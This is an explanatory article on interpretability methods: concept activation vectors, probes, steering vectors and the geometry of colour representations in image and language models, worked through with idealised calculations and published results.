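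The difference between filter and pattern can make a TCAV score misleading. Suppose the network's output for "night scene" depends only on neuron 2 and rises when neuron 2 falls. Moving along the filter, (1, −1), lowers neuron 2, so the score for red is 1 and red seems to raise the output. Moving along the pattern, (1, 0), leaves the output unchanged, which correctly shows that red has no effect on it.

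### Pattern-based vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this correction to concept vectors. Their method predicts each neuron's activation from the label, rather than the label from the activations. The slope for each neuron is the covariance of its activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label. If the label can only be 0 or 1, this slope equals the neuron's average activation on the positive examples minus its average on the negative ones, so the resulting vector, the pattern-based CAV, is the difference of means.

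The pattern-based vector also handles differences in scale between neurons more sensibly. If one neuron's activations were ten times as large, the concept's effect on that neuron would be ten times as large, and so would the neuron's entry in the vector. An ordinary classifier with no penalty on its weights would instead give that neuron a tenth of the weight.

Pahde and colleagues tested which vector was closer to the true direction by using pairs of pictures that differed in only one concept. To make the pairs, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and exchanged body parts of cartoon birds. For each pair, they took the difference between the two activation vectors as the true direction. The pattern-based vectors had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the classifier's vectors did, in all 13 convolutional layers of the image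 network VGG16 and for all three kinds of picture. The classifier's vectors were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, as expected from the example of redness and brightness.

They also tested whether better vectors help to repair a network. They had put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures, so a network could learn to treat a timestamp as a sign of cancer. They then trained the network further, with a penalty for sensitivity along the timestamp vector. Before this training, 62% of the relevance that an attribution method assigned to VGG16's input fell on the timestamp. Vectors from four kinds of linear classifier reduced this share to between 54% and 60%, and the pattern-based vector reduced it to 26%. For band-aids, which occur in the original photographs, the pattern-based vector reduced the share from 51% to 31%, while the classifier vectors reduced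 it to between 43% and 50%.

The advantage was much smaller in two other networks. In ResNet18, the share for timestamps was 30% before the correction, 29% with the classifiers' vectors and 28% with the pattern-based vector. Correcting with the pattern-based vector raised the network's accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 54% to 73%, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%. The evidence that pattern-based vectors point in a better direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they correct networks better.

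The difference of means also has a weakness. Averaging cancels noise only if the noise is unrelated to the label, so the result includes anything that tends to accompany the concept in the examples. Suppose three of every four red pictures in the probe set are bright, but only half of the others are. The average of the red pictures is now (3.25, 2.25), and the difference of means is (1.75, 0.75), which includes some brightness. The classifier still finds (1, −1).

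Pahde and colleagues recommend the pattern for changing a concept inside the network or measuring its effect, but say that a classifier may be better for detecting whether the concept is present. Some later work has adopted their version as the standard. For example, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the baseline for its own method.

### How many neurons does a concept need?

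In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single neurons with whole layers, mainly in the image network AlexNet. They used more than 60,000 pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours. For each concept, they fitted weights to all the filters (channels) of a layer and also picked the one filter that did best alone. The tasks included deciding whether a picture contained the concept and marking the pixels where it appeared.

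On average, combinations of filters beat single filters at both tasks, from the first layer onwards. For some colours, they did up to four times as well. Fong and Vedaldi also varied the number of filters a combination could use in the last convolutional layer. Performance at marking pixels peaked with 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

The large number for colours is surprising, since colour seems simpler than a dog. Deeper layers generally did better at the tasks, but colours were the notable exception. AlexNet was trained to name objects, and most objects can have various colours, so the last layers may have kept only scattered traces of colour. If so, the figure of 128 reflects this layer of this network more than colour in general.

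Counting neurons in this way can also include neurons that don't respond to the concept. In the example of redness and brightness, two neurons together beat the best single neuron even though red changes only one of them, because the other cancels noise. Fong and Vedaldi chose the filters for their smaller combinations by the size of their weights, so they could have included many filters that only cancel noise. Pahde and colleagues found something similar among the neurons with the largest weights in their timestamp vectors. In the pattern-based vector, these neurons responded to timestamps, but in the classifier's vector, some of them responded to other things. *Net2Vec* therefore shows that one can read a concept better from a group of neurons than from a single one, but it is weaker evidence that the concept activates a group.

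This objection applies less to the language-model experiments of Gurnee and colleagues. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons, and varied k. A probe with k = 1 has no second neuron to cancel anything with. For larger k, their two main methods started by keeping only the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. This step would have removed neuron 2, whose average is the same for both.

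Researchers probed seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters for more than 100 features, ranging from the programming language of a file to the occupation of a person in the text. In the early layers, many features, such as "social security", needed a combination of a few polysemantic neurons. Patterns in the weights suggested that the first quarter of a model's fully connected layers (the layers that contain its neurons) used substantially more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broad properties of the context, such as whether the text was Python code.

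Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but many features showed no clear trend. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron and others split into more specific features.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that any neuron has exactly one meaning. Suppose a probe finds a neuron that is active for all Python code but also for much other text. The neuron might respond to several unrelated things, or to something broader, such as code in general. The probe's errors look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the other text to tell them apart. Even then, the neuron might respond to something else in text that nobody has examined.

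### Finding red where there is no red

A probe can also succeed when the layer has no separate representation of the concept. In Olah's example of the code with one neuron per colour-shape pair, a probe can detect red by adding up the four neurons for red shapes. Those four have no more in common in this code than any other four, so a probe for "red circle, green star, blue square or yellow triangle" would work just as well.

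The TCAV score would not reveal this. If a later neuron responds only to the red square, moving along the probe's direction increases the activation of the neuron for red squares along with the other three, so the score for red is 1. A network with a genuine neuron for red could get the same score.

Leaving one combination out of the probe set is more informative. Suppose the examples contain red circles, squares and triangles but no red stars. In the code with one neuron per combination, the neuron for red stars is never active in the examples, so it gets a weight of 0 in the difference of means, and a red star scores 0. The other red shapes score 1/3 and everything else scores −1/12, so the midpoint is 1/8 and the red star is wrongly classified as not red. In the code with separate neurons for colours and shapes, the same procedure gives the red star 0.75, well above the midpoint of 0.375,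 so it is correctly classified as red even though the examples contained no red stars.

### One vector per layer

A concept vector is valid only for the layer it came from. The lists at two layers refer to different neurons and often have different lengths, so it makes no sense to calculate the cosine similarity between the red vector of one layer and that of another. Nicolson and colleagues instead asked whether two vectors have the same effect. If f is the part of the network that turns the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one, then vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent when, for every input,

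f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

This is easy to satisfy if f is linear, because adding v₁ to the earlier layer then always changes the later one by the same amount. A single ReLU can break it. Suppose f is a ReLU on one neuron, and v₁ adds 1. An activation of 2 becomes 3, so the later layer rises by 1. An activation of −3 becomes −2, but the ReLU turns both into 0, so the later layer does not change, and no fixed v₂ can match both results. Nicolson and colleagues proved that a smooth f allows consistent vectors only if it is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with each step of v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have this form.

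Nicolson and colleagues measured how far the stripe vectors of two layers fell short of exact consistency in ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The vectors matched better than random vectors did, but less well than a vector optimised to fit, and even that one did not fit perfectly. Vectors from different layers may represent different aspects of one concept. When the researchers generated images to match a "car" vector at successive layers, the images for early layers showed box-like shapes and those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars.

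The mismatch between layers can reverse a conclusion. In a network trained on Elements, a collection of synthetic images of coloured shapes, the vector for crosses at one layer suggested that crosses make the class "solid red squares" more likely, while the vector at the next layer suggested that they make it less likely. The classifiers used to find these vectors were both more than 93% accurate. In ResNet-50, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

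To find out how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a layer-consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class. The score is |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers at which the TCAV score is above that of random vectors. It is 1 if the effect has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. With eight layers, one layer that differs from the rest lowers the score to 0.75, and two lower it to 0.5.

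| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer-consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

The means are fairly high, but they only measure whether an effect has the same sign across layers, not whether the vectors mean the same thing. For roughly one pair in four on Elements and one in seven on ImageNet, a researcher who tested only one layer would have had a substantial chance of picking one where the effect had the opposite sign from most layers.

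Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend making vectors at several layers. Erogullari and colleagues say that researchers commonly choose the penultimate layer because later layers capture more complex concepts. That layer is a doubtful choice for red, since Pahde and colleagues note that networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in earlier layers. The best layer also depends on the network's task. In the network trained on Elements, where colour defines many of the classes, classifiers could easily identify colours at every layer.

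## Why does a vector for red also mean "not green" and "not blue"?

Nicolson and colleagues found the extra meanings of their red vector by comparing it with their vectors for other concepts. With photographs, two concept vectors may be similar only because the concepts tend to appear together. The researchers therefore wrote a program to generate the Elements images, so that they could control every association.

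### The Elements experiment

An Elements image contains four objects. Each object has a colour, shape and texture, and varies in size, brightness and position. The simple version uses three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus sign) and three textures (solid, spotted and striped). The standard version adds yellow, cyan, magenta and a fifth shape, the cross.

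The network learns to identify which combinations of two or three properties appear in an image. The simple version has 33 pairs, such as "striped triangles", and 36 triples, such as "striped red triangles", and every image belongs to several of these classes. Detecting stripes and triangles separately is not enough, because the stripes may be on a circle. The network has six convolutional layers, each with a ReLU, followed by an average over all positions and a final linear layer. Nicolson and colleagues trained it until its accuracy exceeded 99.99% on the training images, and it reached 99.98% on new images from the standard version. A network this accurate has to represent the colours, shapes and textures in some form, so the researchers knew in advance which concepts they should find.

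For the red vector, the positive examples were images with four red objects of random shapes and textures. The negative examples were random images from the collection, many of which also contained something red. The researchers made 30 vectors for each concept and compared two concepts by averaging the cosine similarity over pairs of their vectors. They used only pairs with different batches of negative examples, so that shared images could not make two vectors look alike.

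Concepts that exclude each other often had a negative cosine similarity, so the researchers read the red vector as also meaning "not green" and "not blue". When all combinations of properties were equally likely, no two different concepts had a positive association, but this changed when the researchers made red and triangles occur together.

They think the network learned this contrast in training, because red makes green and blue less likely. This applies more to single objects than to whole images. When the colours are equally common, 77% of the images that contain something red also contain something green, almost the same share as among all images. But a single object is never both, and the early layers of a convolutional network look at small regions that often contain only one object.

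Training can also favour contrast because it allows smaller weights. Suppose a layer has one number each for red, green and blue, and the network needs a detector that scores green objects 1 point higher than all others. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) both do this; the second set gives 2/3 for green and −1/3 for red or blue. The first set has a squared length of 1, and the second has a squared length of only 2/3. Anything in training that favours small weights will therefore favour the second set, which counts red and blue against green.

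### An idealised calculation

The explanation is plausible, but the negative cosines are weak evidence for it, because the way researchers make the vectors would produce negative cosines anyway. The following idealised calculation assumes k equally common colours whose codes e₁, e₂, …, eₖ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the network itself doesn't oppose them. It uses the difference of means and ignores noise.

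The average over all colours is m = (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k. Shapes and textures are equally common in both sets of examples, so they cancel out, and the vector for colour i is

vᵢ = eᵢ − m

The dot product of each code with m is 1/k, and so is the dot product of m with itself. For two different colours this gives

vᵢ·vⱼ = 0 − 1/k − 1/k + 1/k = −1/k

and the squared length of each vector is 1 − 2/k + 1/k = (k − 1)/k. Dividing the first by the second gives the cosine similarity:

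cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = −1/(k − 1)

With three colours, the vector for red is proportional to (2, −1, −1) and the vector for green to (−1, 2, −1). Their dot product is −3 and each has a squared length of 6, so their cosine similarity is −0.5. With six colours it is −0.2. Leaving red out of the negative examples doesn't change the direction of its vector, because subtracting the average of green and blue, (0, 1/2, 1/2), from red, (1, 0, 0), gives (1, −1/2, −1/2), which is half of (2, −1, −1).

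The result also holds when the codes aren't at right angles. If every pair of codes has the same cosine similarity c, subtracting the mean removes what they share, and the cosine between any two of the resulting vectors is still −1/(k − 1) for any c below 1. For three colours, that is −0.5 whether their codes are very similar (c = 0.8) or slightly opposed. In this idealised layer, the cosine between the vectors therefore doesn't depend on the angle between the codes.

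In the Elements network, the raw activation vectors of a red image and a green image probably don't point in opposing directions. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the cosine similarity of the two vectors can be negative only after something has been subtracted from them.

Nicolson and colleagues used linear classifiers rather than differences of means, but the result should be similar. Every image contains exactly four coloured objects, so a component of the weights that counts all colours equally adds the same amount to every score and doesn't help separate red from the rest. A penalty on large weights will remove that component. By symmetry, the classifier weights green and blue equally, which again gives (2, −1, −1). Using different batches of negatives doesn't change this, because every batch has roughly the same average. Real activations also vary with size, brightness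 and many other properties, and the resulting noise in the vectors should pull the measured cosines towards 0.

The contrast can also make a network seem to use a concept that it doesn't use. Suppose the output for "striped triangles" rises with triangles and stripes but doesn't depend on squares. The vector for squares is proportional to (3, −1, −1, −1) over the four shapes, so moving along it reduces the triangle number and lowers the output for every image. The TCAV score for squares is then 0, which suggests that squares lower the output.

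This "not green" is weaker than a logical negation. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) examines negation in CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a common space. If the concepts' vectors are spread out evenly like the colour vectors above, the best vector for "not x" is the reverse of the vector for x. But then "not red" and "not green" have a cosine similarity of −0.5, even though every blue object is both not red and not green. For the same reason, "not chair" is closer to "penguin" than to "not penguin".

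### More colours, weaker contrast

In the standard version of Elements, the negative similarities were weaker, and the average similarity within each group varied roughly with the number of concepts in it. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the weaker similarities to the larger groups. In the idealised calculation, larger groups also weaken the negative similarities, but the average for textures should not change.

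| Group | Simple version | Predicted cosine | Standard version | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 3 | −0.50 | 6 | −0.20 |
| Shapes | 4 | −0.33 | 5 | −0.25 |
| Textures | 3 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 |

We can't tell from the weakening whether the contrast comes from the network or from the comparison. The squared length of a sum of vectors can't be negative, so the average cosine similarity between pairs of k vectors of length 1 can't be below −1/(k − 1). A network that pushed six colours as far apart as possible would therefore also produce an average of −0.2.

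The more colours the group has, the closer the vector comes to meaning just "red". With three colours, the vector is (2, −1, −1), and red accounts for 4/6, or 67%, of its squared length and green for 17%. With six colours, the vector is (5, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1), and red's share rises to 83% while green's falls to 3%.

Nicolson and colleagues doubt that natural images would show such neat groups, because real concepts rarely divide into a few exclusive options. In their vectors for ImageNet photographs, the associations were indeed less clear-cut, and the strongest were between things that occur together. "Field" was most similar to "grass" and "earth", and "sidewalk" to "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", presumably because many of the hedges in the examples stood next to a path or road.

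Unequal frequencies can also reverse the sign of the cosine similarity. Suppose 90% of objects are grey, 5% are red and 5% are green, again with codes at right angles. The overall average is almost entirely grey, so "red minus average" and "green minus average" share a large "not grey" part, which makes up almost half of each vector's squared length. Their cosine similarity is about +0.42, so the vectors look related even though red and green still exclude each other.

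Concept vectors from real photographs do form opposed groups, however. Erogullari and colleagues made concept vectors from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels such as "beard", and found blocks of concepts whose vectors point in similar or opposite directions. This is less surprising with such labels. If a label has only two options, k is 2 and the formula gives −1, so the two vectors are exact opposites whatever the network does.

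### Opposites that look alike

The same algebra leads to a more surprising prediction, which Nicolson and colleagues happened to test on pictures of skin lesions. They took a network trained to recognise ImageNet photographs, trained it further to detect melanoma, and made vectors for features that dermatologists look for. Experts had labelled each feature as regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), or absent.

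With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, barely better than guessing. When the negatives were instead images without the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, still below the 80–90% for simple things such as a ruler in the picture. But concepts with opposite meanings now often had the most similar vectors. "Regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures", and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared when the negatives were random.

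Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the vectors for the opposites were similar because they shared a negative set. Let r, i and n be the codes for regular, irregular and absent, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The two vectors are r − n and i − n. Their dot product is 1, because only n·n remains, and each has a squared length of 2, so their cosine similarity is +0.5. They are similar because both contain −n, or "not absent". If the three labels were equally common and the comparison were with all images, their cosine similarity would be −0.5.

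The measured cosine of 0.11 has the predicted sign but is well below 0.5. One possible reason is noise, because classifiers with this accuracy produce unreliable vectors. If only 22% of each vector's squared length were signal and the noise in the two vectors were unrelated, a true cosine of 0.5 would appear as 0.11. Another possible reason is that the network places regular and irregular lesions farther from each other than from "absent". If they were equally far from "absent" and 1.33 times as far from each other, the cosine would also be 0.11. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

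The researchers concluded that the vectors did not represent the concepts they were named after, and that nobody should interpret the TCAV scores based on them. This seems right if the goal is to learn how the network treats irregular vessels in particular. The vectors may still mean something like "irregular vessels rather than none", which would be useful for studying that contrast.

### Simplices in classifiers and language models

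The three colour vectors, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a regular simplex. A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. Researchers have found such shapes in many networks, which one might take as evidence that networks represent mutually exclusive concepts with vectors that point away from each other.

The best-known case is neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes in classifiers that keep training after they stop making errors on their training examples. The average last-layer activation vector of each class, minus the overall average, approaches a corner of a regular simplex. With C classes, any two of these centred averages have a cosine similarity close to −1/(C − 1). *No Fear of Classifier Biases* (2023) describes this as the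 largest equal separation that C vectors can have.

The definition includes subtracting the overall average, so the negative sign is no more informative here than it was for the colours. *Neural Collapse Terminus* (2023) notes that vectors at right angles can produce the same shape once their average is subtracted. The final layer's weights are more informative, because nothing is subtracted from them. They line up with the centred averages, so the weight vectors of different classes are opposed, and an activation vector that points towards one class lowers the outputs of the others. This is a real contrast inside a network, but it applies to classes that compete for a single label. In Elements, colours are not classes, and an image can belong to "red squares" and "green squares" at once.

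Language models also choose among competing options when they predict the next word. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that later theoretical work has extended neural collapse to language models by treating this prediction as a kind of classification. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and colleagues make the most direct claim about exclusive categories, that a simple set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a simplex. They studied the vectors that the language model Gemma uses to score each possible next word, and estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

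Their theorem has a condition, which Park and colleagues give in a poster. The vectors of the k alternatives form a simplex with k corners if, for any way of dividing probability among the alternatives, there are contexts that give each one its share. This seems reasonable for colours, since a text can make "red" as likely or unlikely as one wants.

However, a simplex in this sense doesn't have to be regular. Any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, even if their vectors are nearly the same, so the theorem doesn't imply that red means "not green". Another of their results suggests that the vectors for rival concepts should be somewhat similar. They found that the vector for "animal" is at a right angle to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", so the vector for "mammal" is the whole vector for "animal" plus an extra part. If colours work the same way, red and green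 share a "colour" part. Suppose this part and the extra parts all have length 1, and the extra parts for red and green have a cosine similarity of −0.5. The complete vectors then have a cosine similarity of +0.25, and the contrast appears only after one subtracts the "colour" part.

Critics doubt that the simplices reflect anything the model has learned. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with categories of random, unrelated words and found simplices there too. They also appeared when random numbers replaced the model's trained output vectors. The published version calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Gemma's space has 2,048 dimensions, and a few random points in that many dimensions almost always form a simplex.

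A second objection, which matters more for contrast, concerns how Park and colleagues measure angles. They first whiten the output vectors, which makes the vectors' entries uncorrelated. Bau explains that whitening is meant to put concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, but suspects gaps in the assumptions behind the proofs. According to the critics, whitening pushes nearly everything towards right angles. In their test, the vectors for joy and sadness came out roughly at right angles instead of opposed, so the method is not much use for deciding whether red is opposed to green.

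The criticism doesn't rule out every difference between real and random categories. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, also got simplices from random words, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. Slides by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) on *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* include a comparison with shuffled vectors, and present the cosine similarities between real concepts as reflecting how closely WordNet relates them. Finding a simplex therefore means almost nothing, but its size and position may carry some information. In the final version of the abstract, which also covers the model LLaMA-3, Park and colleagues write about "polytopes", a broader class of shapes, instead of simplices.

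### "A rather than B" in language models

Researchers often build the contrast into a vector on purpose when they want to steer a language model, which means adding a vector to its activations while it writes to change its output. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common methods. Activation Addition runs two contrasting prompts through the model and subtracts one activation vector from the other. Contrastive Activation Addition averages such differences over many pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of texts that contain the same question but different answers, only one of which shows the target behaviour.

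A vector made in this way means "A rather than B" because it is built from that contrast. When no matching B is available, researchers commonly subtract the average of the whole dataset from the average of the examples with the behaviour, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). The idealised calculation uses the same subtraction, so the vectors for several equally common, mutually exclusive behaviours should have negative cosine similarities even if the behaviours are unrelated in the model.

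An experiment with single words shows most clearly how the choice of B affects steering. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) made vectors that push a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". They asked the model to guess a word from one of two kinds of clue list. Both kinds contained clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", but one added clues for "bank", such as "teller", and the other added clues for "treasury", such as "bonds". The vector was the average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of list.

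Adding the vector "bank minus treasury" to the model Llama-3.1-8B reliably turned sentences that would have ended in "treasury" into sentences about a bank. But when the model would otherwise have written "lender" or "branch", the output changed to some other neighbouring word. This may be because, if the words have codes at right angles, the vector raises the score for "bank" by 1 and lowers the score for "treasury" by 1. The score for "bank" therefore rises by 2 relative to "treasury" but only by 1 relative to "lender".

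Wang and colleagues then averaged the vectors contrasting "bank" with each of five rivals, and did the same for 14 other target words. Another language model rated the results from 0 (no shift towards the target) to 2 (a clear shift).

| Sentence would normally lead to | One rival | Average of five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The target word | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| A rival used to make the vector | 0.66 | 0.79 |
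| A related word not used to make it | not reported | 0.59 |
| An unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Averaging helps because all five vectors have the same target but different rivals. If the codes are at right angles, "bank" makes up half of the squared length of "bank minus treasury", but 83% of the squared length of the average over five rivals. The effect on unrelated sentences also grew slightly. The ratings for rivals in the two columns are not quite comparable, because the sentences for the averaged vector involved all five rivals and those for the single vector involved only one.

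The researchers also compared the single vectors for three of the targets. Vectors with the same target but different rivals had cosine similarities of about 0.3 to 0.4. The idealised value is 0.5, for the same reason as with the skin lesions, except that these vectors share what they add rather than what they subtract. Labelling all five vectors "bank" would give one name to directions about 70 degrees apart.

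Experiments with whole sentences give similar evidence. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated the usual difference vector from 100 pairs of sentences with positive and negative sentiment. They then found the ten main directions in the activations of the positive sentences alone. In two Gemma models, these directions accounted for only about 10% of the difference vector, and those of the negative sentences did no better. The ten main directions of the two sets combined accounted for at least 95%. The pattern was weaker for political leaning and for the model Qwen. For sentiment, at least, the vector seems to encode mainly the difference between the two sets, which is hard to see in either set alone.

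However, a wide gap between positive and negative examples doesn't guarantee that the vector will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of that gap and the success of steering.

### Is the contrast in the network or in the examples?

Every object in an ordinary Elements image has exactly one colour, so we can't tell from these images whether the network's codes for red and green are opposed. Suppose each object contributes one code for "an object is here" and another for its colour. If we added the same vector to every colour code and subtracted it from the object code, the activations for every possible image would stay the same. The angle between the red and green codes can change, though, so it depends on what we treat as the absence of colour.

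One remedy is to use colourless objects as the negative examples. If the colour codes are at right angles and colourless objects have no colour code, the vectors for red and green should have a cosine similarity of 0. If colourlessness has a code as strong as those of the colours, it acts like the shared "absent" set in the skin lesion example, and the cosine similarity rises to 0.5. A clearly negative value would be good evidence that the network itself represents red and green with opposing directions.

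It is hard to find an object that the network treats as colourless. A grey patch on a screen consists of equal amounts of red, green and blue light, so an early layer may respond to it as a mixture of all three. Subtracting that response would then give (2, −1, −1) again. The network has also never seen colourless objects, so it may respond to them in odd ways. It would be better to include several kinds of colourless object, such as grey and black ones, in the training images and check whether they all give the same result.

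Another test is to add the red vector to the activations for a green object and see whether the network still outputs "green". This shows whether later layers treat red as evidence against green, but only if the vector doesn't already subtract the other colors. The table shows the change in two possible outputs for "green". The first depends only on the green number, while the second also decreases as the red and blue numbers increase.

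| Weights of the output for "green" | Adding (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | Adding (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | −1/3 | 0 |
| (−1/2, 1, −1/2) | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The usual red vector, in the first column of results, lowers both outputs because it subtracts some green directly. A fall in the green output after adding this vector therefore doesn't show that the network contains contrast. The vector (1, 0, 0), which might come from using colourless negatives, lowers only the output that uses red as evidence against green. Any large change to the activations might disturb the output, so a researcher should also add shape or texture vectors of the same length and check that they lower the green output less than the red vector does.

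Researchers can also test whether a network treats red as evidence against green without using concept vectors. If the training images include colourless objects, they can take a picture of one green square and three colourless circles, paint one circle red, and measure how the network's output for "green squares" changes. The correct answer stays the same, so if the output consistently falls, and falls less when the circle's texture is changed instead, that would show that the network treats red as evidence against green.

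## Is colour encoded as separate directions or as a continuous shape?

The calculation for the Elements images assumed that each colour excluded all the others equally, so red excluded yellow as much as it excluded cyan. People see the hues as a closed wheel, on which red shades into orange and then into yellow. If a network encodes colour in this way, its vector for red should still point away from green, but also partly towards yellow.

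### Six rivals or a circle

The six colours in the standard Elements images are spaced 60 degrees apart on the HSV colour wheel, which most drawing programs use. The table shows the cosine similarity red should have with each of the other five after subtracting the average over all six.

| Other colour | Six equal rivals | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Green | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Cyan | −0.2 | −1 |
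| Blue | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Magenta | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 |

The sums have to be equal because subtracting the average makes the six vectors add up to zero, so red's dot product with their total is also zero. If all the vectors have length 1, red's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot products with the other five must add up to −1. An average over the colours, such as the one Nicolson and colleagues gave for each group of concepts, is therefore −0.2 under both hypotheses, and only the individual pairs can distinguish them. In the simple version of Elements, even the pairs can't, because its three colours are 120 degrees apart on the wheel, which gives each pair a dot product of −0.5, the same as separate directions would give.

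The pixel values already form a circle of this kind. A screen makes yellow by switching on its red and green lights, so red is (1, 0, 0), yellow is (1, 1, 0) and cyan is (0, 1, 1). After subtracting the average, (½, ½, ½), red has a cosine similarity of 1/3 with yellow and magenta, −1/3 with green and blue, and −1 with cyan. If we also remove brightness, the part that the three numbers share, the similarities exactly match those for the circle. An image network could therefore show a circular pattern just by passing on its input. Training it to tell six colours apart would presumably push it towards making all six equally different from one another.

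### A hundred hues

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured colour vectors much more finely in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They studied three models that answer questions about pictures: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In each, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the words of the question.

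The researchers made pictures of a single square in 100 hues, spaced evenly around the HSV wheel, and recorded the vectors that the language model receives. For each hue, they averaged the vectors, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. This is another difference of means, so some pairs of hues must have a negative cosine similarity regardless of how the models encode colour.

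The cosine similarity between two hues fell smoothly as the distance between them grew to about 90 degrees, reached a minimum beyond that, and then rose again. This pattern fits neither equally separated directions nor a flat circle. If a hundred hues had equally separated directions, every pair would have a similarity of about −0.01. On a flat circle, similarity would keep falling until the hues were 180 degrees apart. The hues formed a closed but warped loop, with the greens bunched together.

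The three models' tables of similarities agreed closely, with correlations of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.98. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the pattern is a universal result of mapping continuous colours onto discrete meanings. That goes further than the evidence, since all three models received the same pictures and much of the pattern could have come from the pixels.

The loop also helps predict what the models do. In one task, a model saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and had to pick the one closest to a target colour. The researchers measured its confidence as the score of its chosen answer minus the average score of the others. They then tested how well this correlated with how clearly the chosen colour stood out as the most similar to the target. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.84 when they measured similarity by the cosine similarity of the hue vectors, and 0.60 to 0.66 when they used distance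 on the HSV wheel. Both measures correctly predicted the model's choice around 70% of the time.

### Why the loop bends

A loop can produce this rise and fall if it bends through more than two dimensions. Suppose two dimensions contain an ordinary circle and two more contain a circle that goes round twice as fast. A hue at angle θ then has the vector

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) / √2

and two hues that are Δ degrees apart have a cosine similarity of (cos Δ + cos 2Δ)/2. Red now gets 0 with yellow, cyan and magenta, and −0.5 with green and blue, which again adds up to −1. The similarity reaches its minimum of −0.56 at about 104 degrees and climbs back to 0 at 180.

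Adding a third circle that goes round three times as fast as the first can place all six colours on the loop equally far apart. If the three circles contribute 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 of the squared length, every pair of colours has a cosine similarity of −0.2. A real network can therefore lie anywhere between the two columns of the table.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains why a network might bend its curves. The next layer takes weighted sums of a vector's entries. On a flat circle, the weighted sum that peaks at red stays positive for every hue within 90 degrees of red, which is half the wheel. On the bent loop, the weighted sum along red's direction drops to 0 at 60 degrees. Extra dimensions thus allow sharper and more varied responses to hue, but those responses also ripple at hues further away.

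Because the colour loop is bent, the cosine similarity between distant colours can mislead. Red has the same similarity with cyan as with yellow, although cyan is three times as far along the curve. Modell and colleagues assume only that cosine similarity reflects distance between nearby values, and from this they prove that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept itself. Adding up many small steps around the loop therefore gives a better measure of how different red and cyan are for the network than their cosine similarity does.

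### Why the greens bunch together

Savietto and colleagues first attribute the bunching of the greens to language, because the model has one word for a wide range of hues. In their conclusion, they leave open whether the bunching comes from the language model's vocabulary or has another cause.

A simpler explanation is that equal steps around the HSV colour wheel do not look equally large to people, and a wide stretch of the wheel looks green. A network that copied human perception perfectly would also bunch the greens, so the comparison with the HSV wheel can't show whether the bunching comes from perception or from words.

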